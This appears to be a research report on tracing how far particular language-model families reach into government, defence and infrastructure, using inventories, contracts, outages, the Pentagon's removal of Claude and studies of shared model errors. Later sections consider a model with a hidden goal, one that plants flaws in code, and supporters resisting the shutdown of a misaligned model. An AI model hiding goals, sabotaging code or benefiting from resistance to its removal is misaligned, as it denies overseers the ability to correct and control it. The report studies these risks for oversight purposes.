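Many agencies did not report where their AI systems came from. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that only about 1,600 entries, or 44%, include how the agency obtained or developed the system. The gap is wider for the 445 uses that agencies call high-impact, meaning that AI is the main basis for a decision with serious effects on people. AI Analytics' *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it* found that 115 of these name a vendor and 330 leave the field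 blank. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounts for roughly two-thirds of the blanks, because it reported 215 high-impact uses and named a vendor for almost none of them. A model family could be used throughout the department's hospitals without appearing in the vendor field.

A completed box may not identify the model either, as these high-impact entries show:

| What the agency wrote | System | What a reader can infer |
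|---|---|---|
| Microsoft / OpenAI | Vocational Assessment Assistant Tool, Social Security Administration | An OpenAI model, probably GPT, bought through Microsoft |
| Microsoft | Copilot for Microsoft 365, Oak Ridge National Laboratory | The product, but not the model inside it |
| Thomson Reuters | CoCounsel AI, Justice Department | The software company only |
| Open source development | LotusAI, an assistant for reactor development, Idaho National Laboratory | Perhaps an openly available model, but not which one |
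| AI Service Provider | Licence plate reader, FBI | Nothing |

At least four of the 115 completed supplier fields name OpenAI, including one that spells it "Open AI", which a search for the usual spelling would miss. OpenAI's models would account for 0.9% of high-impact uses if they were in only those four systems, and 75% if they were also in every system with a blank supplier field. The true share is probably near the bottom of this range, because many high-impact systems recognise faces or read licence plates, which language models seldom do, but this can't be confirmed from the supplier field.

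Copilot is harder to classify because it can run both GPT and Claude. An analyst could reasonably assign most federal use to GPT, since Microsoft kept Claude out of its government clouds. But the analyst would need to know which cloud each agency uses, and Microsoft could change the models without any agency revising its entry.

The main inventory also leaves out most everyday office use. OMB lets agencies report 20 common uses of commercial software in a separate file, including drafting documents, writing code and managing computer security. In that file, 37 of 45 agencies (82%) named Microsoft Copilot, according to Das and colleagues. Copilot appears in under 3% of the main inventory's entries, so an analyst who used only that inventory would badly underestimate how widely agencies use the models inside Copilot.

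Following a model family from year to year is difficult too. Agencies rename their uses, and 704 entries from 2025 have no identifier. Das and colleagues compared titles and descriptions by computer and checked the likely matches by hand, but could link only 1,332 of the 2,133 entries from 2024 to an entry from 2025. If Claude disappears from an agency's list, the agency may have stopped using it or only rewritten the entry.

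A reliable count by family is therefore impossible with the published data. OMB could fix much of this by adding a required field for the developer and version of each model. Vendors might object to disclosing technical details, and OMB's December 2025 purchasing rules tell agencies to avoid forcing vendors to disclose model weights (Edwards, 2026, *White House AI Action Plan*). But a model's name is much less sensitive than its weights, and the same rules already require agencies to request some information from vendors of language models.

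### Seats, users and decisions

Even a complete list of models would not show how much work each one does. An agency may buy employee licences that nobody uses. Employees who do use a model may ask it only to tidy their emails, or may rely on it to decide who receives a benefit.

The file on commercial software includes a field for numbers, but it doesn't separate licences from users. OSHRC's *Consolidated AI Use Cases* (2025), a return from the commission that hears workplace safety disputes, has a single column for "Estimated # of Licenses/Users". The US International Trade Commission's return, USITC's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026), lists 11 uses. Nine of them name Microsoft 365 Copilot, each with "1-100" licences or users. USITC has at most 100 Copilot users if the same employees account for all nine uses, but adding up the rows would give as many as 900.

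The largest published figure for employee access to chatbots comes from Eric Ueland, a senior OMB official. FedScoop reported him as saying that over three-quarters of the 24 large departments and agencies known as "CFO Act" agencies had each deployed a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. That means at least 190,000 employees have access, across at least 19 agencies. Ueland gave ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini as examples but did not break the figure down by product, and some employees with access may never use the chatbot.

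Records of decisions are the scarcest. The entry for the Social Security Administration's Vocational Assessment Assistant Tool is among the most informative. It lists OpenAI and shows that the tool is in full use, belongs to the office for disability information systems and is labeled high-impact. The tool places one developer's model close to decisions about people's incomes, but the published supplier list doesn't include the number of claims involved.

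Suppose an agency has 1,000 seats for such a tool. In one month, 300 employees use it on 6,000 claims, and its advice changes the result in 200 of them. A rival tool with twice as many seats could change no decisions if its users only drafted letters with it. The numbers of decisions that the tool informs and changes matter most for a model family's footprint, and an agency could estimate them by having staff decide a sample of claims without the tool.

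The high-impact label is a rough guide to where such decisions are, but agencies apply it narrowly. Brookings identified 32 uses that agencies classed as affecting people's rights or safety in 2024 but did not label high-impact in 2025. One was a machine-learning system that sorted threats at FBI field offices. For more than half of the 32, the agency said that AI was not the main basis for the decision. But if agents read reports in the order a program ranks them, a report near the bottom may wait for days, even if a person makes every final decision.

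The inventory also contains little evidence about authority. Das and colleagues found that entries often name someone who can review or correct an output but seldom explain how that person weighs the output against other evidence. Entries for fewer than one in five high-impact uses listed an established training programme for operators.

### Purchasing deals

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates terms on which any US agency can buy, including agreements under a programme called OneGov. *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* (Konkel, 2026) describes a OneGov agreement from October 2026, in which a Maryland company offers agencies discounts on software licences and pilots until September 2028. GSA also keeps a catalogue of long-term contracts, the multiple award schedule, and runs USAi.gov, a site where agencies can use models from several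 developers. Anthropic was on both, except for a break in early 2026. These records show what agencies can buy, and the terms are the same whether an agency has never placed an order or uses a model every day.

Spending records track use more closely, but they miss indirect purchases. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis written for Congress, reports only one Anthropic contract on USAspending.gov, the public database of federal spending. It was an $18,960 award from the State Department in 2026. Yet Government Executive found Claude in 25 inventory entries, many of them from the Department of Health and Human Services, which had no such contract. The department presumably obtained Claude through a cloud company, a reseller or other software, so searching the database for Anthropic's name would miss this use.

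GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) that some agencies awarded new contracts to obtain AI, while in other cases companies introduced it to them. If a vendor adds a model to software that an agency already rents, the agency's spending records may not change.

Security approval can determine which model family spreads first. Brock Webb studied the main US statistical agencies, which produce data such as the census, and found that one vendor's products made up 46% of the AI tools they bought. He attributes this to the timing of approvals under FedRAMP, the government's security review for cloud services, rather than deliberate choice. If he is right, the vendor's lead may shrink once its rivals pass the review, unless switching has become too difficult by then.

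### Defence contracts and classified networks

The Defense Department is exempt from the inventory, so the public evidence about its models comes mostly from contracts and announcements. In July 2025, it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, the maker of the Grok models. *Cursory analysis of LLMs in the US Gov July 2025* (2025) counts them together as an $800 million contract. But the $200 million is a ceiling, so the department could spend most of the money with one developer, and the equal ceilings don't show that it uses the four developers' models equally.

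Access to classified networks matters more than a contract's size because the most sensitive military work happens on them. In June 2024, Anthropic said it was the first AI company to deploy frontier models on the US government's classified networks. Harris and Cho report that by 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies in its classified systems. The eight companies did not include Anthropic, whose products the Pentagon was removing.

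The eight approved companies may not supply eight different model families, because the agreements cover services as well as models, and a cloud company on the list might supply another developer's model. Approval permits use, but it does not show how much the models are used, or whether they summarise intelligence reports or help to choose targets.

According to the Wall Street Journal, as cited by Brookings, the Defense Department used Claude through its contract with the software company Palantir in the operation that captured Venezuela's former president, Nicolás Maduro. The case shows that dependence on a model can be hidden even in a military operation, because a list of the department's direct suppliers would have shown Palantir. The report does not establish what Claude did in the operation or whether anyone checked its work.

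### Chinese military tenders

*Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) cites work by Cheung and Lau, who collected procurement records from China's military, the People's Liberation Army, in the second half of 2025. In some of these records, the military explicitly requested tools based on DeepSeek, a Chinese model family whose weights anyone can download. Researchers can therefore count requests for this family directly, which they can rarely do using the supplier field in the US inventory.

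These tenders may be especially valuable because downloaded models leave few other traces. However, a tender shows only what the buyer wanted. The army may have cancelled the purchase or received a tool that nobody uses, and a secret project would probably not advertise for suppliers. The number of tenders that name DeepSeek also doesn't measure its share, since other tenders may leave the choice of model to the contractor.

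*Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* also distinguishes stated adoption, such as an inventory entry or a tender, from routine use. It looks for routine use by searching public documents for signs that a language model wrote them. This method could detect AI use that an office never reported, but it would miss models used to sort files or write code. Finding machine-written text also does not by itself identify the model family that wrote it.

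### Electricity, water, transport and telecommunications

Infrastructure is harder to trace through government records because private companies run much of it. The US inventory has 131 entries on energy and the environment and 79 on transport, but they describe what federal agencies do, so a power company that used Claude in its control room would not appear. The entries also include much AI unrelated to the large model families. In transport, for example, the high-impact systems with named suppliers include airport body scanners and identity checks from companies such as Leidos and IDEMIA.

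One energy entry covers MauroGPT, an assistant that Idaho National Laboratory, a nuclear research centre, is testing for engineering work on a small reactor. The supplier box lists it as an open-source development. "GPT" is also a general term for a type of language model, so the name is not evidence that the assistant uses OpenAI's model family. The title suggests that the assistant helps engineers and does not run a reactor.

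For *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used a language model to search 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 companies listed on British stock exchanges, and linked 970 of the companies to a sector of critical national infrastructure. In 2025, 45.2% of all reports described the company's own use of AI, up from 13.8% in 2020, but only 19.2%, or about 300 reports, mentioned an AI supplier.

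Microsoft appeared in 98 of the 2025 reports, Google in 47, Amazon in 42 and OpenAI in 38, while 65 reports mentioned an outside supplier without naming it. The counts are by supplier rather than model family and cover listed companies in every sector, so they don't show any family's share of the electricity or water sector. They also leave out state-owned and privately held operators.

The search was also imperfect. Jaworski and Sutton tested it on 474 passages that a person had labelled, 33 of which mentioned a supplier. The language model found 91% of those 33, but a third of the passages it flagged did not mention a supplier. They did not check whether the model identified the right supplier. The counts are good enough to show that companies name few suppliers, but too rough to rank Google, Amazon and OpenAI.

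Annual reports are also vague about companies' dependence on AI. Of the 2025 reports, 41.2% mentioned AI as a risk, but only 12.2% mentioned risks from AI suppliers, and only 4.3% described how a specific AI risk could arise and what the company was doing about it. Energy was among the sectors least likely to mention AI risk.

Developers sometimes disclose uses of their models that operators do not. Harris and Cho report that in June 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5 to what it called "a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers" as part of Project Glasswing. The project had given about 50 partners an earlier version in April because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The announcement links a named version of Claude to infrastructure security. Anthropic did not specify in it which sectors the providers belong to, or whether they let the model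 change their software or only report flaws to their engineers.

That difference in role matters more in infrastructure than almost anywhere else. A water company could use the same model in three ways:

| Role | Invented example | How an error or hidden goal could take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Answers staff questions | An engineer asks how to restart a pump | The engineer follows bad advice |
| Writes code or settings | The model drafts a new program for the pump's controller | An engineer installs the program without finding the fault |
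| Acts on equipment | The model changes the pump's speed itself | The change happens at once, unless another system blocks it |

An annual report could describe all three roles as using AI to improve efficiency. If a company moved the model from the first role to the third, the company's number of seats might fall because fewer engineers would need to ask the model questions, while the model's authority over the water supply would rise sharply.

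To measure one family's reach in these sectors, regulators would need each operator to report the developer and version of every model it uses, including models inside other companies' products. Operators would also have to report each model's role, how many people or machines depend on it, which actions it can take without approval and how long it would take to replace. Publishing these details for individual sites could help attackers, so operators could report in confidence and regulators could publish only totals by family and role. A regulator could then report, for example, that one family answers questions at 40 water companies, writes controller programs at six and acts on equipment at one.

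## Outages, bans and forced withdrawals

A sudden loss of a model family can reveal uses that sales figures, surveys and inventories can miss when nobody records the model's name. If an insurer's claims department slows down every time GPT fails, the department depends on GPT, even if its only AI invoice comes from a software vendor. Researchers call such a loss a natural experiment because something outside their control takes a model away from some users while others keep theirs. The difference between the two groups shows how much the first group depended on the model.

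Suppose GPT fails on a Tuesday. Insurers that use it settled 100 claims each on Monday and settle 60 on Tuesday. Insurers that use other models go from 100 to 95, because Tuesday is a quieter day. The effect of losing GPT is the first change minus the second:

(60 − 100) − (95 − 100) = −35

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It removes the influence of anything that affected both groups equally, such as the quiet Tuesday.

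The result does not mean that GPT normally handles 35% of the claims, because some staff will have switched to another model or worked by hand. If u is the share of work that normally depends on the model, and s is the part of that share that users manage to replace during the outage, then:

measured drop = u × (1 − s)

A 35% drop in claims processed during an outage could mean that GPT normally handles 35% of claims and nobody found a replacement, or that it handles 70% and staff took over half of its work. The size of the drop depends on both how much GPT is used and how easily it can be replaced, and researchers can separate the two only if they know what users did instead.

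### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023, citing privacy concerns. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used the block to study how much programmers relied on the chatbot. They followed 1,786 programmers in Italy and 6,407 in Austria and France through their public activity on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They mainly measured whether, on a given day, a programmer published a release, which is a finished version of a program that others can download.

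On an average day, about 2.4% of the programmers who listed an employer or other organisation published a release. On the first two working days after the block, that share fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about half, in Italy compared with Austria and France. The difference was not significant over the next three working days in the study.

The halving amounts to only about a dozen fewer people publishing a release a day. About 960 of the Italian programmers listed an organisation, and some 23 of them would normally publish a release on a given day. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no effect on programmers who listed no organisation, and no significant change in broader measures such as the total number of recorded GitHub actions. Their summary, that the output of Italian developers fell by around 50%, is therefore broader than their findings support.

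Many Italians probably regained access to ChatGPT during the block, so the quick recovery does not show that they could manage without it. On the first working day of the block, Google searches in Italy for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped far above the level that Kreitmeir and Raschky predicted from other EU countries. That week, use of a hard-to-block route into the anonymity network Tor rose by nearly a tenth. Kreitmeir and Raschky think releases dropped because people spent time getting around the block. If so, even the results from the first two days reflect the effort of restoring access more than the value of the model.

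Later studies of the same ban produced different results. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of Italian programmers' work, except that they resolved fewer reported problems. Less experienced programmers produced more during the ban. *Beyond Code* (2025), which compared matched groups of open-source developers, found that productivity in Italy fell significantly and returned to its earlier level after the ban ended. The studies measured output differently and compared different people, which may explain much of the disagreement. An estimate of a model's reach based on only one of them could be wrong even about the direction of the effect.

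The ban is also old evidence, from a time when ChatGPT was about four months old and few firms can have built much around it. The authority blocked the chatbot, so a programmer whose coding tool called an OpenAI model in the background may not have been affected.

### Outages and trading software

Outages are shorter than bans but happen far more often. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a register of AI service failures from January 2025 to October 2026. It includes 303 disruptions at Anthropic and 175 at OpenAI that affected software developers and lasted between an hour and a day. These total 838 hours at Anthropic and 887 at OpenAI, about 5% of the period for each.

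Wu compared these failures with activity on Ethereum, a blockchain, or shared ledger, that anyone can read. Traders there run automated programs, or bots, to profit from opportunities such as price differences between exchanges. The ledger records when a new bot is released and every trade it makes, so Wu could check separately whether an AI outage slowed how fast people wrote bots or how much the bots traded.

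People wrote new trading code more slowly around an eight-hour outage at Anthropic or OpenAI. The table compares the number of accounts that released such code with the normal rate.

| | Accounts releasing trading code | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the outage | 67% of normal | 49–92% |
| One day later | 82% | 57–117% |
| Two days later | 66% | 51–86% |
| Three days later | 123% | 90–169% |

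Wu's explanation is that programmers who were nearly finished missed their final tests on the day of the outage, while those at an earlier stage were late two days afterwards. Some of the delayed work then came out on the third day, although the interval for that day includes no change. Over the four days, releases were about 15% below normal. The drop on the first day was twice as large, so a study of that day alone would have counted postponed work as lost.

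During outages at any of the AI companies, bots still carried out 99% of their usual number of arbitrage trades, which exploit price differences. A bot has to act within milliseconds and a request to a language model takes seconds, so a model could hardly take part in the trade itself. Wu found the same pattern on Base, a faster and cheaper network linked to Ethereum. During OpenAI outages there, bot operators created 24% fewer contracts (the programs that run on a blockchain), but arbitrage trading continued at its normal rate.

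Some of the bots that kept trading were presumably running code that a model had helped to write. An outage removes the model but leaves that code running, so the drop in activity understates the family's footprint wherever the model's work is software. A regulator who looked only at trades would miss this and conclude that these markets barely use large language models.

Most research on outages and markets cannot make this distinction. In the study that the FSB cites, Cheng, Lin and Zhao compared share trading during ChatGPT outages with trading at other times. Wu points out that market totals cannot show whether an outage interrupted live trading or the development of trading software. At least four more studies of AI outages and trading appeared in 2026, two of them on cryptocurrencies. According to Wu, this research has relied on outages at one or two AI companies and has not sorted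 them by cause.

In some lending markets, a trader can repay part of a struggling borrower's debt and take the collateral at a discount, which is called a liquidation. In Wu's main sample, liquidations during outages ran at about a quarter of the rate on nearby days. Wu does not explain the drop, and it is weak evidence that liquidation bots stop working without AI, because liquidations come in bursts when prices move. In the outages that Wu could follow from beginning to end, liquidations were already unusually rare in two of the three periods before the failure began.

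### What a short outage can hide

Neither the Italian nor the blockchain data show which model people turned to when they lost their usual one. Switching can take minutes for the many businesses that already pay both Anthropic and OpenAI, so an outage at one company could leave much of its customers' work unaffected. Wu's main daily estimates combine outages at both companies, so they do not show the effect of losing a single model family. In a separate estimate for OpenAI, new trading programs on Ethereum fell to 68% of their usual rate during hours when OpenAI was down.

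People can also keep what they learn from a model. Wu cites Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), who found that after several months of using an AI assistant, customer support staff kept their faster pace when it went down. An outage there would have shown almost no dependence on the assistant, even though it had changed how everyone worked.

The cause of an outage also affects what can be inferred from it. AI companies gave no cause in 95% of status reports. Where they did, 27% of the disruptions came from a cloud provider and 19% from too much demand. A cloud failure can take down several model families at once, along with the customer's own website, so nobody can attribute the resulting drop to one family. Overloads tend to happen when users are busiest, so an ordinary day is a poor comparison. When Wu adjusted for cloud failures on the same day, the drop in new trading code barely changed.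 Few organisations could make the same adjustment for their own outages, because they would not know the cause.

A drop in output also doesn't measure how much the lost work mattered. If a hospital's pharmacists check prescriptions themselves while a model is down, the hospital's output figures may not fall, even if it badly needs the model.

### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

A withdrawal that lasts for months gives users no reason to wait for the service to return, so it tests replacement more fully. The largest public example began on 27 February 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. Claude was then the only large language model publicly known to be running on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*

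Anthropic had asked for its contract with the department to rule out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models were too unreliable for such weapons. The Pentagon insisted on using the software for all lawful purposes and said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting a critical capability (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). When the talks failed, the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate court.

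| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump orders agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months to phase it out |
| 6 March | A Pentagon memo gives military commanders and contractors 180 days |
| 26 March | A judge in California temporarily blocks Trump's order and one of the two designations |
| 27 August | The same judge permanently blocks that designation as unconstitutional and procedurally unlawful |
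| 10 September | A senior Pentagon official puts the move away from Claude at about 90% |
| 25 September | A federal appeals court in Washington upholds the other designation by two votes to one |
| October | The Pentagon announces that it no longer uses Anthropic's products |

The two rulings concern different laws, so both can stand. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' defence work, while civilian agencies remain free to use it. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the appeals court majority's finding that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing national security work. The judges thus accepted that whoever shapes a model can affect what it does for every customer. A misaligned model raises a similar safety concern, except that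 the unwanted behaviour would serve the model's own ends instead of its developer's.

### What the military used Claude for

The removal revealed details about the military's use of Claude that no inventory had contained. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that Claude sat on top of existing software and worked more like a chatbot than an independent agent. It had no connection to weapons. A source familiar with the military's use of Claude told CBS News that its main task was to search and summarise large numbers of intelligence reports (*Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*).

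Much of this work took place inside Maven Smart System, Palantir's intelligence and targeting platform. People familiar with the system told the BBC that analysts fed data from it into Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential targets (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). Officials also often used the technology to write one-page briefs for their superiors.

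Claude therefore seems to have had little or no authority over weapons but to have played a part in some very important decisions. A commander who approves a strike still depends on the person or system that chose the facts in the brief. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day, with a person still involved in the decisions. He was describing the military's use of AI in general, not Claude alone. The actual staffing is not public, but if 50 officers each worked an eight-hour shift a day, each target would get 24 minutes of one officer's time.

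### Asking contractors about their reliance

Shortly before Trump's order, the Pentagon asked Boeing and Lockheed Martin how much they relied on Claude. Boeing's defence division said it had no active contracts with Anthropic. A company without a contract could still depend on Claude through Microsoft's office software or a supplier's product. Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" from losing Claude because it did not depend on any single model vendor, O'Brien and Toropin reported.

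The department later ordered more of its contractors to assess and report their reliance, according to a Reuters report in Air Force Times. Their answers could be some of the best evidence of how far one model family reaches through other companies' products. But the contractors had a reason to understate their reliance, because the department wanted it to end.

Within days of the order, some companies were already replacing Claude, according to an investor in defence start-ups cited by Capital Brief. Others waited to see how the dispute would end, Harris and Cho report. The ban may have increased Claude's use elsewhere. Anthropic said that more than a million people signed up each day in the first week of March, many of them apparently in sympathy with its position. A count of users would have shown only growth, because the new users outnumbered the few who left, but those few did very important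 work and the new users' work probably mattered less.

### Estimates of replacement time

Predictions of how long the Pentagon would need to replace Claude ranged from minutes to 18 months, mainly because people were describing different parts of the job. Installing a new model takes minutes, according to Scientific American, which quotes a source close to Palantir calling the swap simple. But in mid-March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to start moving operations in Iran to another model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

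The longest estimate comes from Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security. He told Reuters that certifying a replacement system for military use could take 12 to 18 months. Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026) applied the upper figure to the whole task of replacing Claude and attributed it to users inside the department. Capacity's article closely follows the Reuters report, so the two are probably not independent estimates.

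Much of the remaining work involved what people had built around the model. Maven used prompts and automated procedures that programmers had created with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. One source told Reuters that Palantir would have to replace the model and rebuild parts of the software. Developers elsewhere in the department stood to lose agents they had made to search large amounts of data. Some staff went back to doing such searches by hand in Microsoft Excel.

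Staff also had to learn what kinds of mistakes the new models make. Kahn told Scientific American that people who had spent months with Claude knew which of its answers to check. She worried that they would keep looking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. A model family can therefore be hard to replace safely even when a rival performs just as well on average.

### How long the removal took

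Claude was still in use when the six-month deadline passed in late August. On 10 September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, said the move off Anthropic was about 90% complete (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He did not explain whether he meant 90% of systems, users or work. The remaining 10% may have included the uses that were hardest to replace. In October, more than seven months after Trump's order, the department told MeriTalk and the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

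Accounts conflict over whether Maven had stopped using Claude. Michael said in September that all work on Maven had moved to other models "months ago". Several people told the BBC that Claude was embedded in Maven and that the department had used it for intelligence and for operations against Iran as recently as the week before the October announcement. Michael had an interest in reporting progress, while the BBC's sources included contractors and former officials, some anonymous, who may not have seen the whole system. Both accounts could be partly true if Palantir had moved Maven's main functions while some users kept older tools. If informed people disagree about whether one well-known platform still runs Claude, outside estimates of its use across a whole government should have wide margins of error.

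The delay is also a poor measure of how long replacement had to take. Some staff moved slowly because they preferred Claude, and one federal technology chief planned to wait in the hope of a settlement, according to the Reuters report in Air Force Times. The March court order may have encouraged such hopes, although it did not block the second designation. The United States was also at war with Iran, which made commanders less willing to disrupt their intelligence work. A department with no reason to wait might have finished sooner. However, the October announcement does not prove that every supplier had removed Claude from every product the military uses.

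The withdrawal was a natural experiment with no comparison group and no published measure of output. Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster. A contractor told Reuters that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Neither provided measurements. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home could match four hours on government systems, but attributed the difference to the military platform's lack of agents and connections to other software. That comparison reflects the whole working environment, so it cannot show the value of Claude alone.

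Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any developer might fall behind its rivals, and Anthropic's supporters could agree with him on that. With several approved model families, the department should be able to drop one faster next time, if it designs its procedures to work with more than one model.

### The June export controls

The US government forced a much faster withdrawal in June 2026. On 12 June, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer, according to Harris and Cho. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored the models.

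The 18-day withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could make a good natural experiment. A researcher could compare companies that had started using Fable 5 with similar companies that had stayed on older Claude models or on GPT. Nobody appears to have published such a study. The measured effects would probably be small, because few customers had time to depend on either model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public only three days before the controls began, and had released Mythos 5 only to a small group.

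The controls also covered only two versions in the family. A programmer who lost Fable 5 could go back to an older Claude model with the same account and software. If output had stayed level, it might have been because Claude as a whole was easy to replace, or only because one Claude model was a good substitute for another. Removing only some versions cannot show which explanation is right, so it provides little evidence of how much users depend on the family.

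### How long a distrusted model would stay

Like the FSB's criticality indicators, these events concern what happens when a model stops, not what a misaligned one could do while it runs. The two are connected, because the disruption from removing a model affects how readily people will switch it off. A hospital that can easily switch off a model can do so at the first sign that it is deceiving staff. But if doing so would close the emergency department, managers will want stronger evidence before they act, and may keep the model running while they look for a replacement.

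Suppose a company discovers a hidden goal in a model that makes 200 payments a day without human approval. The model would make at most 200 more payments if the company withdrew it the same day, but 36,000 more if the company kept it running for the 180 days that the Pentagon allowed. Extra checks could reduce the danger in the meantime, but the company may no longer employ the staff to do them.

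The Pentagon would probably need less than seven months to remove a model in a real emergency. Officials were removing Claude over a contract dispute, and nobody had shown that it was working against them. With evidence of sabotage, they could have switched it off first and replaced it later, accepting slower intelligence work. Still, the episode shows that people may resist the removal of a model they like even if the model does nothing to encourage them, and a misaligned system that did excellent work would have the same kind of supporters.

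The June withdrawal shows that a developer can remove a model far faster than its customers can replace it. The developer can do this only if it is willing to and the copies run where it or a cooperative cloud company can stop them, so nobody can recall a model whose weights are on thousands of private computers.

Even a complete shutdown would leave the model's earlier work in place. The trading bots in Wu's study kept running when the AI services failed, and the procedures that programmers built for Maven with Claude Code remained when the Pentagon chose other models. If a misaligned model had hidden a flaw in such code, users would have to find and rewrite that code as well as replace the model. They would need to know which parts the model had written, and coding tools often don't label them.

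## Experiments on whether copies and related models act alike

Replacing a distrusted model protects an organisation only if the new model does not have the same problem. When the Pentagon moved from Claude to other models, it removed any flaw unique to Claude but kept any that the replacements share. Researchers have begun to test how much models have in common, mostly by looking for shared errors. Some experiments look for traits or weaknesses that pass from one model to another, and very few observe models acting together. Only experiments on joint action bear directly on k, which in the formula for effective reach is the share of one family's deployments that would act toward another's end.

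### How often models give the same wrong answer

Copies of one model version have the same weights, so they should give the same answer, right or wrong, if they receive the same input and the software always picks the most likely word. Researchers have to measure how often sibling models, or models from rival families, give the same answer.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on three sets of tasks. In the first, 349 models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions for a public ranking on Hugging Face. In the second, 71 models, many of them commercial, answered 14,042 questions for Stanford University's HELM ranking. In the third, 20 models rated how well 60 CVs matched 30 job descriptions.

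Two good models often agree because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. HELM questions have three wrong options, so models picking among them at random would match a third of the time. The pairs tested matched 60% of the time on average. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the pairs matched 42.3% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% for random picks.

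They then estimated how much of this matching was associated with particular features of a pair of models. The last row of the table adds their separate estimates for each model's accuracy and for the combination of the two. A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average.

| Feature of the pair | Change in matching on Hugging Face | Change in matching on HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
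| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | No data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

On Hugging Face, sharing a company and base architecture mattered more than accuracy. Pairs that shared both matched about 14 points more often than otherwise similar pairs that shared neither. On HELM, accuracy mattered about six times as much as sharing a company. Related models share more errors, but strong models from rival companies also share many. In the CV test, the effect of sharing a company was too small to distinguish from chance.

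An average over all of a company's models can hide pairs that are very similar. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of which also handles images, gave the same answer to 97% of the HELM questions that both got wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, a model from another company, Writer, matched on 99.87%. Both were wrong on roughly 3,100 questions, about 22% of the total, and their answers differed on only about four of these. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models. A customer might therefore be able to uncover hidden dependence by comparing an unnamed model's mistakes with those of known models. A close match would be a reason to question the vendor, though it would not prove where the model came from.

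Shared training data can also cause shared errors. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, show that if the data contain no examples of some rare group, every model trained on the data may fail on that group, and retraining on the same data will not help.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which every firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, an applicant's chance of getting no interview would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. When the firms used a variety of language models, about 20% of applicants got no interview. Some of these rejections may reflect poor candidates whom any sensible firm would reject, rather than shared mistakes.

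If every firm used the same model for the same job, all of them would reject the same three-quarters of applicants. When firms used different models from a single company, the share of applicants rejected by every firm was only slightly higher than with randomly chosen models. The big difference in this test was therefore between using one model version and using several. An analyst who treats a whole family as a single model may overstate how often its members make the same errors.

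### Correcting agreement for accuracy

Kim and colleagues' main measure ignores every question that either model got right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, kept all the questions and subtracted the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

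A score of 0 means that two models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracies would, and a score of 1 means that they always agree. If each question has four options and the models have accuracies a and b, then:

chance agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/3

The first term is the chance that both are right. The second is the chance that both are wrong and choose the same one of the three wrong options.

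Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time and give the same answer to 91% of the questions, while two weaker models are each right 50% of the time and give the same answer to 67%. Chance alone would make the strong models agree on 81% of the questions and the weak ones on 33%. Both pairs are therefore about halfway between chance and complete agreement, which gives each a corrected score of about 0.5, even though the strong models' raw agreement is much higher.

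The full measure also uses the probabilities that models assign to each option. If one model gives option A 51% and option B 49%, and another gives them 49% and 51%, their top answers differ, so a simple count of answers would record a complete disagreement even though the probabilities are almost identical.

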